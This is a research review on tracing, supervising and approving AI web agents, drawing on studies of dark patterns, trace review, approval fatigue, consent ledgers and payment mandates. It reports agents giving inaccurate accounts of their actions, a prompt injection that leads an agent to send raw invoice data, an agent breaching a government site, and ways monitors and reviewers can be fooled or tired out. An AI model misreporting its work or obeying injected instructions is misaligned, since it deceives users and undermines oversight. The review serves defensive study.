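1. The authority prepares a set of possible canaries and secretly selects some of them.
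2. It puts the selected canaries in content that the agent is about to read, for example an unusual product name on a web page.
3. It notes when the agent reads the content, then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the model provider.
4. The provider searches the model inputs it logged in that window. If one contains enough of the canaries, the provider identifies the session and the account behind it.

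An exact string of characters works if the operator, the person or company running the agent, isn't trying to avoid detection. A dishonest operator could remove the string by having a program reword every page before the model receives it. For such cases the researchers use "semantic canaries", which are combinations of properties such as a page's subject, type and style. The agent needs this information to do its task, so removing it also makes the agent less useful.

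A narrow time window reduces false matches because fewer calls are searched. Suppose a semantic canary combines five independent properties, each found in one model call in ten. By chance, one call in 100,000 would have all five. A search of a million calls would return about ten false matches on average, while a search of 10,000 would return 0.1.

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol with agents that communicate with people, browse the web and carry out cyber tasks. They report "near-perfect detection" with exact strings when the operator wasn't trying to evade it, and say that semantic canaries withstood attempts to disguise the content. They also found that a provider could search its logs at the scale of a large service.

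The protocol works only if the agent is still active or will later read the marked content. It couldn't have helped Services Australia, which learned of the agent's visit 12 weeks afterwards. A website could avoid this problem by putting a unique reference in every page it serves, so that one is already in place when something goes wrong. The provider must also have kept the relevant log. The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers, because no outside provider receives the input.

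It could considerably reduce privacy. A provider would have to keep account-linked records of what its customers' agents read, and each search would cover the sessions of people who had done nothing wrong. A false match could expose one of them. Someone could also abuse the system to identify a journalist or a competitor whose agent was reading a public website. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers will accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and record them for audit. But they also assume that the provider keeps each request secret from the agent's operator, so the operator could not object.

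If the authority shows the marked page only to the suspected agent, the protocol itself also causes the agent to see a different page from other visitors. The authority should keep a copy of the canary it added, because a later investigator might otherwise mistake it for an attack.

### How long the records last

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. They cite as an existing example Anthropic's terms as of May 2025, under which the company kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

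A 30-day limit on keeping records is short for a user who discovers a wrong purchase on a monthly card statement. It would also have been too short for the Medicare case, which OpenAI documented up to 54 days after the breach. OpenAI still had records because the agent was its own. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day limit and nobody had flagged the run, the provider might have had no records left to review.

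In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers zero data retention, under which they didn't store inputs and outputs unless the law required it. The customer's own trace may then be the only record of what the model received, and the provider would have no log to search for canaries. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can get these agreements, mainly to reduce misuse. But a hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to want one, and could keep its own encrypted trace.

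Deleting the content of model calls still leaves some privacy risk. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes an attack that infers a research agent's prompts and its user's traits from the agent's network traffic. Even a bare list of the sites an agent visited can therefore be sensitive.

### Duties to log and report

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events, as far as the provider could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU hadn't explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

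The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. These systems must record events automatically, and the text adopted in 2024 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A shopping agent like Marta's probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't guarantee her a log even once they apply.

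The Australian government accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. This created no new legal duty for companies at that point, and the details of any future duty, such as the deadline and the records a company must hand over, remained open. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described a firmer commitment, reporting on 10 November 2026 that the country would make AI companies report immediately when their models "go rogue".

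A deadline would also have addressed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. It could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email to Services Australia, but not the time before that, when neither organisation had noticed the breach.

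## How well people supervise agents on web pages

A supervisor has a chance to prevent an incident by watching the agent work, checking the finished result or approving its actions one at a time. Researchers have mostly tested these arrangements in small studies, and people missed many errors even with the relevant page or trace open.

### Watching an agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, page designs that manipulate visitors into choices they may not want. They built 16 websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each had one dark pattern and one ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment.

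They first tested six agents alone. Four ran on the Browser Use scaffold and used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini versions each fell for six of the 16 designs. Of the two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use fell for two designs and stopped to ask its user about four, while OpenAI's Operator fell for none and stopped to ask about five.

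Agents often avoided a design by accident, for instance by taking the first product with a reasonable price. They also didn't always act on the problems they recognised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in its basket and checked out anyway.

Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people. Each person did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, so about 11 people did each task alone and about 11 supervised it. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator's run beside a text version of its plan. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and they could pause it or skip the task. The table shows how often people avoided each design.

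| Design | People alone | People supervising Operator | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 33% | 80% | Asked |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% | Asked |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Asked |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% | Asked |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% | Asked |
| Bait and switch | 70% | 92% | Avoided |
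| Details delayed or obscured | 70% | 100% | Avoided |
| Layout that favours one option | 91% | 100% | Avoided |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | 83% | 100% | Avoided |
| Nagging | 83% | 100% | Avoided |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | 91% | 100% | Avoided |
| Misleading claims about what others did | 100% | 91% | Avoided |
| Unnecessary steps, too many options, false deadlines, shaming (four designs) | 100% each | 100% each | Avoided |

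The study's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Each figure is based on about 11 people, so one person changes it by about 9 percentage points, and both declines could be due to chance.

On average, people avoided 72% of the manipulative designs when acting alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Part of the improvement came from Operator itself, which avoided 11 designs without help, so its supervisors only had to leave it alone. On the five designs where Operator asked for help, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when acting alone and 54% of the time when supervising.

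Skipping a task also counted as avoiding its dark pattern. Supervisors often stopped when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but it means the percentages don't show how many tasks were completed.

Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Four people said they looked only at the item Operator had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Questionnaires gave weaker evidence. People reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

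Marta could make the same mistake while watching her agent buy kettle B. She might check B's price and rating carefully but never look at kettle A, though she would have compared the two if she were shopping herself. She would then take in less of the page than people ordinarily do, even if the server had sent her and her agent the same content.

The evidence that supervision raised workload comes from interviews. Eight people described switching between the plan and the video, and often missed actions when the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Because participants watched recordings, they couldn't question Operator or take control, as they could have with a live agent. A live session might therefore be less frustrating, but it would also last longer because of the waiting, which the researchers used recordings partly to avoid.

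### Checking a finished run

Many users will do something else while the agent works and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of supervision, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent whose trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

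In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result. The hardest task, calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

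One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two. A supervisor who reads only the log can't catch such an error. An attacker who has taken over the agent could also falsify its account, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research which found that people rarely notice this deception.

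Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants correctly identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

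The specification was also the slowest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which suggests a weakness of the flowchart. A chart of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried one of them out badly.

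In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs by a GPT-5 agent, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

| Result | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
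| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People took 41 fewer seconds per error found with the new display, but they did not find more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer.

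The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a low confidence rating was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The size of this effect is very uncertain because people missed only 11 errors with each display, and its 95% interval extends almost to zero.

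The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may do worse than 13 out of 24.

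### Errors that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what prompts people to check more closely. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they checked less when stakes were low, time was short or the tool had worked well before. Some realised how little they had checked only after an obvious failure, such as a reference to an article that didn't exist.

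The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't detect in two others, and failed the checks in the last two, where a comment pointed out the problem.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people typed and moved the mouse about as much as they did with correct code.

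People went beyond the required automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their tests or questions produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. For instance, one billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

People readily identified the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of their attention because they couldn't submit the code until it passed the checks. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, so this evidence is tentative.

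These percentages apply to programming, where success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But web tasks can also look successful when they aren't. When Daniel's agent buys the coffee grinder, the page shows "Thank you for your order" whether he pays £48 or £55. Checking that the order went through won't reveal that the agent exceeded his £50 limit, so he also needs to check the price.

That comparison takes no special skill, whereas experienced programmers in the study found far more defects than beginners. People may therefore be better at catching simple shopping errors. But a web agent's work is harder to check in another respect, because a user who opens the product page may get different content from what the agent read, while a programmer can open the same file the agent wrote and run it again.

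### Evidence from approval prompts

An agent that asks permission for each action may send its user hundreds of requests. Each needs only brief attention, but people may take less care as the requests multiply, which is called approval fatigue. The best field evidence comes from coding agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

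A short permission prompt can give the user almost no information about what they are approving. For example, a user who approves a request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a web agent might ask permission to click "Buy now" without stating the price.

The 290 reports can't show how often approval fails. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness. People also have little reason to report a prompt that they read and answered correctly. Turning prompts off is different from reading them carelessly. Zhong and colleagues say users turned prompts off because answering so many was a burden, but some users may have just wanted the work done faster.

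*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a sign of trust. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about in the human-in-the-loop condition, and 67% in a condition where they had written their own permission rules. The 67% figure covers only actions that those rules sent to them for approval, so it doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

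None of these studies tracks how carefully the same people check one request after another, so none can show whether fatigue sets in. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined an action when explicitly prompted, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, and someone who has answered prompts all week may behave differently.

### Better displays or limited attention

Researchers disagree about how much a better display can help. Tang and colleagues recommend marking on the page which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which manipulative cues it found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had disappointing results in their third study, but they also think displays can be improved, for instance by showing what the agent looked for and couldn't find.

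*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that displays alone can't solve the problem. Good supervision requires knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing. People maintain both by doing the work themselves, but an agent takes that work away. A more capable agent therefore leaves its supervisor less prepared for its rare failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

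Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations rely on the same judgement that supervisors are losing, and can increase misplaced trust. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, developers count the approvals as success, and training then makes the agent produce more such summaries.

Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence for declining skills comes from other activities, such as endoscopy and essay writing. The hour-long studies above can't test for a decline over months. In the programming study, people improved after seeing their first results, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The weaker claim, that better displays aren't enough, has more support, because people in the controlled comparison missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with both displays.

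Some failures do depend on the display. If a prompt leaves out the price, even an attentive user can't judge it, so the prompt has to change. The display also has to change when people can barely see the content, such as the low-contrast text in the phone study by Li and colleagues. When the information is present and people overlook it, a new layout may help only a little.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, and several of their proposals would change the interface. One would have the supervisor record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and have people regularly do the task without AI. A company can arrange this, but Marta has nobody to take over while she rests.

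Users can also do some of the supervision before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits and planned with the agent in advance, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work. Planning has a weakness too, because developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who cite the same research.

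Zhong and colleagues try to reduce the number of decisions instead. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. In tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This approach works for only some actions on the web, since a user can review a full shopping basket before buying but can't take back an email the agent has sent.

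### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In one proposal from Mitchell and colleagues, the operator measures a reviewer's performance by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses too many could be given a break, a different task or more training. The paper calls these errors canaries, a word that Chocron and colleagues use for traceable text. It cites research on airport baggage screening, where software tests staff by adding images of prohibited items to X-ray pictures.

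Suppose a shopping service plants 20 faulty requests, such as purchases above the customer's price limit, among 1,000 real ones. If a reviewer catches 16 of them, her estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. If she also flags eight errors among the real requests, there were probably about ten (8 / 0.8), so she missed about two.

This estimate assumes that the real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones. If a service plants only obvious errors, such as absurd prices, it will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. The service also needs to count the good requests that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

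The operator could also use planted errors to run the missing test of approval fatigue, by comparing catch rates early and late in a long session. It would need about 60 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, so it would probably have to pool results from many reviewers.

The scaffold must block a purchase planted as a test even if the reviewer approves it. The test may also change the behaviour it measures. A reviewer who learns that she missed an error may check the next few requests more carefully, as people may have done after the visible failures in the programming study. This would be good for customers, but the measured rate wouldn't apply to untested reviewers.

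Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

An error planted in the wording of a request tests only whether the reviewer reads the request. To test whether she would notice that the agent's view of a page differs from hers, the operator could change a price in the agent's copy and leave her copy alone. She could catch that error only if the request included the price the agent had read.

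## What a confirmation request should show and what approval should cover

A confirmation request can show the user the agent's summary of what it is about to do, or the page as it appears in the user's browser. Either can mislead the user, because an agent that has misread the page will repeat the mistake in its summary, and the user's copy of the page may lack the text that influenced the agent.

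Suppose Marta asks her agent to book a refundable double room for 14 May, for at most €120. The agent works in a remote browser that isn't logged in to her account. The page it receives lists the double at €110 with no refund, but the agent misreads the next room's "Free cancellation" label as applying to the double. Marta belongs to the hotel's loyalty scheme, so when she opens the page herself, it offers free cancellation on every room.

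| | Room | Price | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's request | Double, 14 May | Up to €120 | Refundable |
| Agent's summary | Double, 14 May | €110 | Free |
| Page in Marta's browser | Double, 14 May | €110 | Free |
| Order the agent will submit | Double, 14 May | €110 | No refund |

Marta compares the summary with her page, sees that they match and approves a booking she didn't want. Her page is accurate for her but not for the agent's session. She needs to see the last row, which the scaffold can often read from the checkout form in the agent's browser without relying on the model.

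Agents' descriptions sometimes differ from their actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using three agents and found that this mismatch was the most frequent error. In one travel booking, the agent's list of actions gave 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

### When current products ask

The table compares three browser agents, using OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

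| | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Asks first | Not allowed | Asks first, or has the user finish the purchase |
| Sending a message | Asks first | Depends on the mode | Asks first |
| Sensitive sites | Pauses if the user leaves or becomes inactive | Asks before every action on certain sites | Asks before opening certain sites |
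| What the user can review | The current state and the agent's actions | Each action, or a plan with the websites and approach | A log of each step, and the tab itself |

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In manual mode, users of the newer side panel approve each action, while users of the older one can approve a plan in advance. In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks only when needed. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask in the third mode, but some actions, such as entering sensitive information on a website, need explicit permission in every mode.

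SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's agent asked before buying anything during the pilot. Anthropic's current guide prohibits purchases altogether, which avoids badly informed approvals but also means the agent can't finish Marta's booking.

Google launched Chrome's agent in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Ordinary code checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, so the confirmation request for those sites doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. This restriction would also leave it little chance of detecting that the agent had misread a cancellation label.

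Parker also describes how the full design deliberately keeps the model from seeing content embedded from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, though the user still sees it. Chrome's first version was simpler than the full design.

When Chrome asks the user to take over at the payment page, the user sees the page from the agent's own session. Seeing that page would have helped Marta if it stated the hotel's refund terms, but it would not have shown her why the agent chose that room.

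In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. For financial transactions, changes to permissions and important messages, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. Developers who use that model through OpenAI's API can set their own rules for when it asks.

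These scores measure whether the model asks, not whether its request is accurate. Marta's agent would have passed, because it did ask before booking.

Unnecessary confirmation requests are harder to measure. OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking on typical ChatGPT prompts, but those tests did not assess web browsing. Google warns that its agent may complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to take over a step it could do itself.

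### Approving a consequence

Even an accurate request can mislead if it covers only the next step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw rows.

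The study's remedy is a "Cumulative Consent Ledger". A recorder logs the agent's actual tool calls, without using the agent's account of them, and keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent makes file z from inputs z_1 to z_k, the ledger records at least all of their sources as sources of z:

L(z) ⊇ L(z_1) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

A file made from raw invoice rows keeps those rows among its sources even if the agent renames the file. Before the agent sends the file, a monitor compares the effect of sending it with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

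The user doesn't see this result. The confirmation request quotes her original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and then gives the combined effect in one sentence: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. She can open the recorded events behind that sentence and decide for herself.

The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

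| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and organising those facts in a ledger may have made no difference. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

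The evidence is stronger for using the monitor to block actions automatically. In tests with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the agents carried out prohibited actions in 110 of 240 malicious runs without the block and 13 of 240 with it. They completed 214 of 240 legitimate tasks without the block and only slightly fewer, 206, with it. But when the recorder missed some events, one agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks, because the monitor also blocked actions it couldn't assess.

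A similar confirmation request would show Marta's word "refundable" next to an order marked "no refund". But the agents in these tests called tools with named inputs, such as a file and a recipient. A web agent may return only a button click, so the scaffold would first have to work out what that click submits.

### How often to ask

Someone who checks only the finished task may have to search a long run for an error and wait while the agent repeats many steps. Someone who checks every step might as well do the task alone. Zhou and colleagues calculate which schedule of checks takes the least time. If the user last checked the run at step i and will next check it at step j, the expected remaining time is:

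T(i, j) = c + P · T*(j) + Σ_m Q(m) · [D(m) + R(m, j) + T*(m − 1)]

Here c is the time one check takes, P is the probability that every step since the last check is correct, and Q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. D(m) is the time to find and explain that error, and R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. T* is the expected remaining time under the best later schedule. A program works backwards from the last step, where the user always checks, and chooses the j that gives the lowest total.

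In a two-step task, suppose a check takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. This example leaves out the time spent explaining errors because it doesn't affect which schedule is best. If each step is correct 90% of the time, checking and correcting the work takes about 14 seconds on average with one check at the end, and 17 with a check after each step. If each step is correct only 70% of the time, it takes 41 seconds with the single check and 36 with two.

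In a study of 48 people, the researchers compared their schedule of checks against a single check at the end. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late.

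Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, which favours frequent checking. The researchers assumed that the shopping agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight steps correctly in 34% of runs. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 92% of runs, and most checks would find no errors.

The model also assumes that a user who checks the run will recognise an error, but Marta checked her booking and missed the mistake. The model minimises only time, so a reversible wrong click counts the same as a mistaken non-refundable booking if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other costs and require a check before any high-stakes action.

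### When more requests make things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. A guard program gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person reviews the first C requests perfectly, and then becomes less reliable:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r(ℓ) is the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests. With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

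Turan ran this simulation on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it asks too rarely, but if it asks too often, the reviewer gets tired and approves them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
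| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model, not a study of human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the shape of the curve isn't based on an experiment. The formula also has no term for rest. Turan had labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, so the percentages don't carry over to a shopping agent whose steps are mostly harmless.

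The table also shows that the reviewer's capacity can matter more than the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who receives every action lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 under the best setting. If fatigue works roughly as Turan assumes, making each request easier to judge may help more than fine-tuning how many the guard sends. An attacker could also tire the reviewer by triggering many harmless requests before a harmful one.

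Turan's formula treats all requests as equally tiring. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the average check took 38% less time under the more frequent schedule, because each check covered fewer steps. Several short requests might therefore take no more attention than a single long one.

### Binding approval to stated values

The user's approval is useful only if the agent submits the order she approved. The price may change before the agent submits it, as with Daniel's coffee grinder. Binding ties the approval to stated values, such as the payee, the items, the total and a deadline. Just before the agent acts, ordinary code compares those values with the actual order. If any of them has changed, the approval lapses and the agent must ask again.

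AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases made by agents, does this with signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs a record of the final checkout and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that displays them and collects the user's signature. No language model may run this screen.
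3. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's record, which ties it to that exact checkout.
4. The company that provides the payment credentials verifies the Payment Mandate before it releases them.
5. The merchant verifies that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches its own record and then completes the sale.

In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, the Checkout Mandate must contain the merchant's full signed response, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

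If Daniel approved a checkout for £48 and the shop then issued a new one for £55, the hashes would differ and the merchant would have to reject the mandate. If the merchant follows the protocol, this rule covers server-side price changes that monitoring the page can miss.

AP2 also works when the user is away. Daniel would sign an "open" mandate in advance, with conditions such as a £50 limit and preferably a short expiry time. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular checkout. The merchant and the payment companies receive both and must refuse a purchase that breaks the conditions. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop it from using one permission for several purchases. An earlier AP2 overview called similar records Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates.

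### What a signature proves

Valid signatures on a purchase approved in person are good evidence that the merchant offered a particular checkout, that someone using the user's credential approved it, and that nobody has altered the record since. When the user is away, her signature covers only the conditions, and the agent's signature covers the purchase.

A verified AP2 mandate records the values submitted for approval, but it doesn't show whether the user read them. It also leaves out the product page the agent read and the options it rejected. Verified mandates are therefore weaker evidence than AP2 suggests when it describes them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

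A signature therefore can't prove that the choice was well informed. If Marta signed for kettle B at €36, the mandate would settle a dispute over whether she approved that price, but it wouldn't show whether she knew that kettle A was available for €32. An investigator would still need the agent's trace to find that out.

Whether a mandate would have prevented the hotel mistake depends on what the merchant included in the checkout, which AP2 doesn't prescribe. If the checkout included the line "no refund" and the screen showed it clearly, Marta could have refused. If it listed only the room, date and price, she would still have the wrong booking, even though every signature would be valid.

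Open mandates have a similar gap, because code can enforce a price limit but not "a cheap, reliable kettle" unless someone translates those words into conditions. An agent that prefers products with a badge could choose kettle B and still satisfy every condition Marta signed.

### Delay and false alarms

The more of the page an approval requires to stay the same, the more often a harmless change will cancel it. People took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request with the ledger. If an advertisement on the page refreshes every 30 seconds, a rule that requires the whole page to stay the same would cancel every approval that took 33 seconds. If the rule covers only the price, and the price changes at random about once every ten minutes, it would cancel about 5% of those approvals.

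The scaffold can reduce this further by checking whether a change matters to the user. A price drop needn't cancel an approval for "€110 or less", but a change from free cancellation to no refund should. Someone has to write these rules, and a rule that omits cancellation terms will miss the kind of error in Marta's booking. An exact hash is stricter, since any change to the checkout record cancels the approval. A merchant could avoid repeated requests by honouring its signed offer for a few minutes.

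A more informative request can also lead people to refuse legitimate actions. In the ledger study, where half of the requests were unsafe, participants refused 14% of the legitimate ones. If the same rates applied when only one request in 100 was unsafe, people would refuse about 148 of every 1,000 requests, and 140 of those refusals would be mistakes. But people would probably become less suspicious as unsafe requests became rarer, so they would refuse fewer legitimate actions and approve more of the unsafe ones.

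Interrupting the user is easiest to justify when they can't undo the action. Marta's agent can compare rooms and fill in the booking form without asking, because she can discard the form. It should ask for confirmation only once, when the hotel has fixed the price and refund terms, and the request should show both as the hotel issued them.
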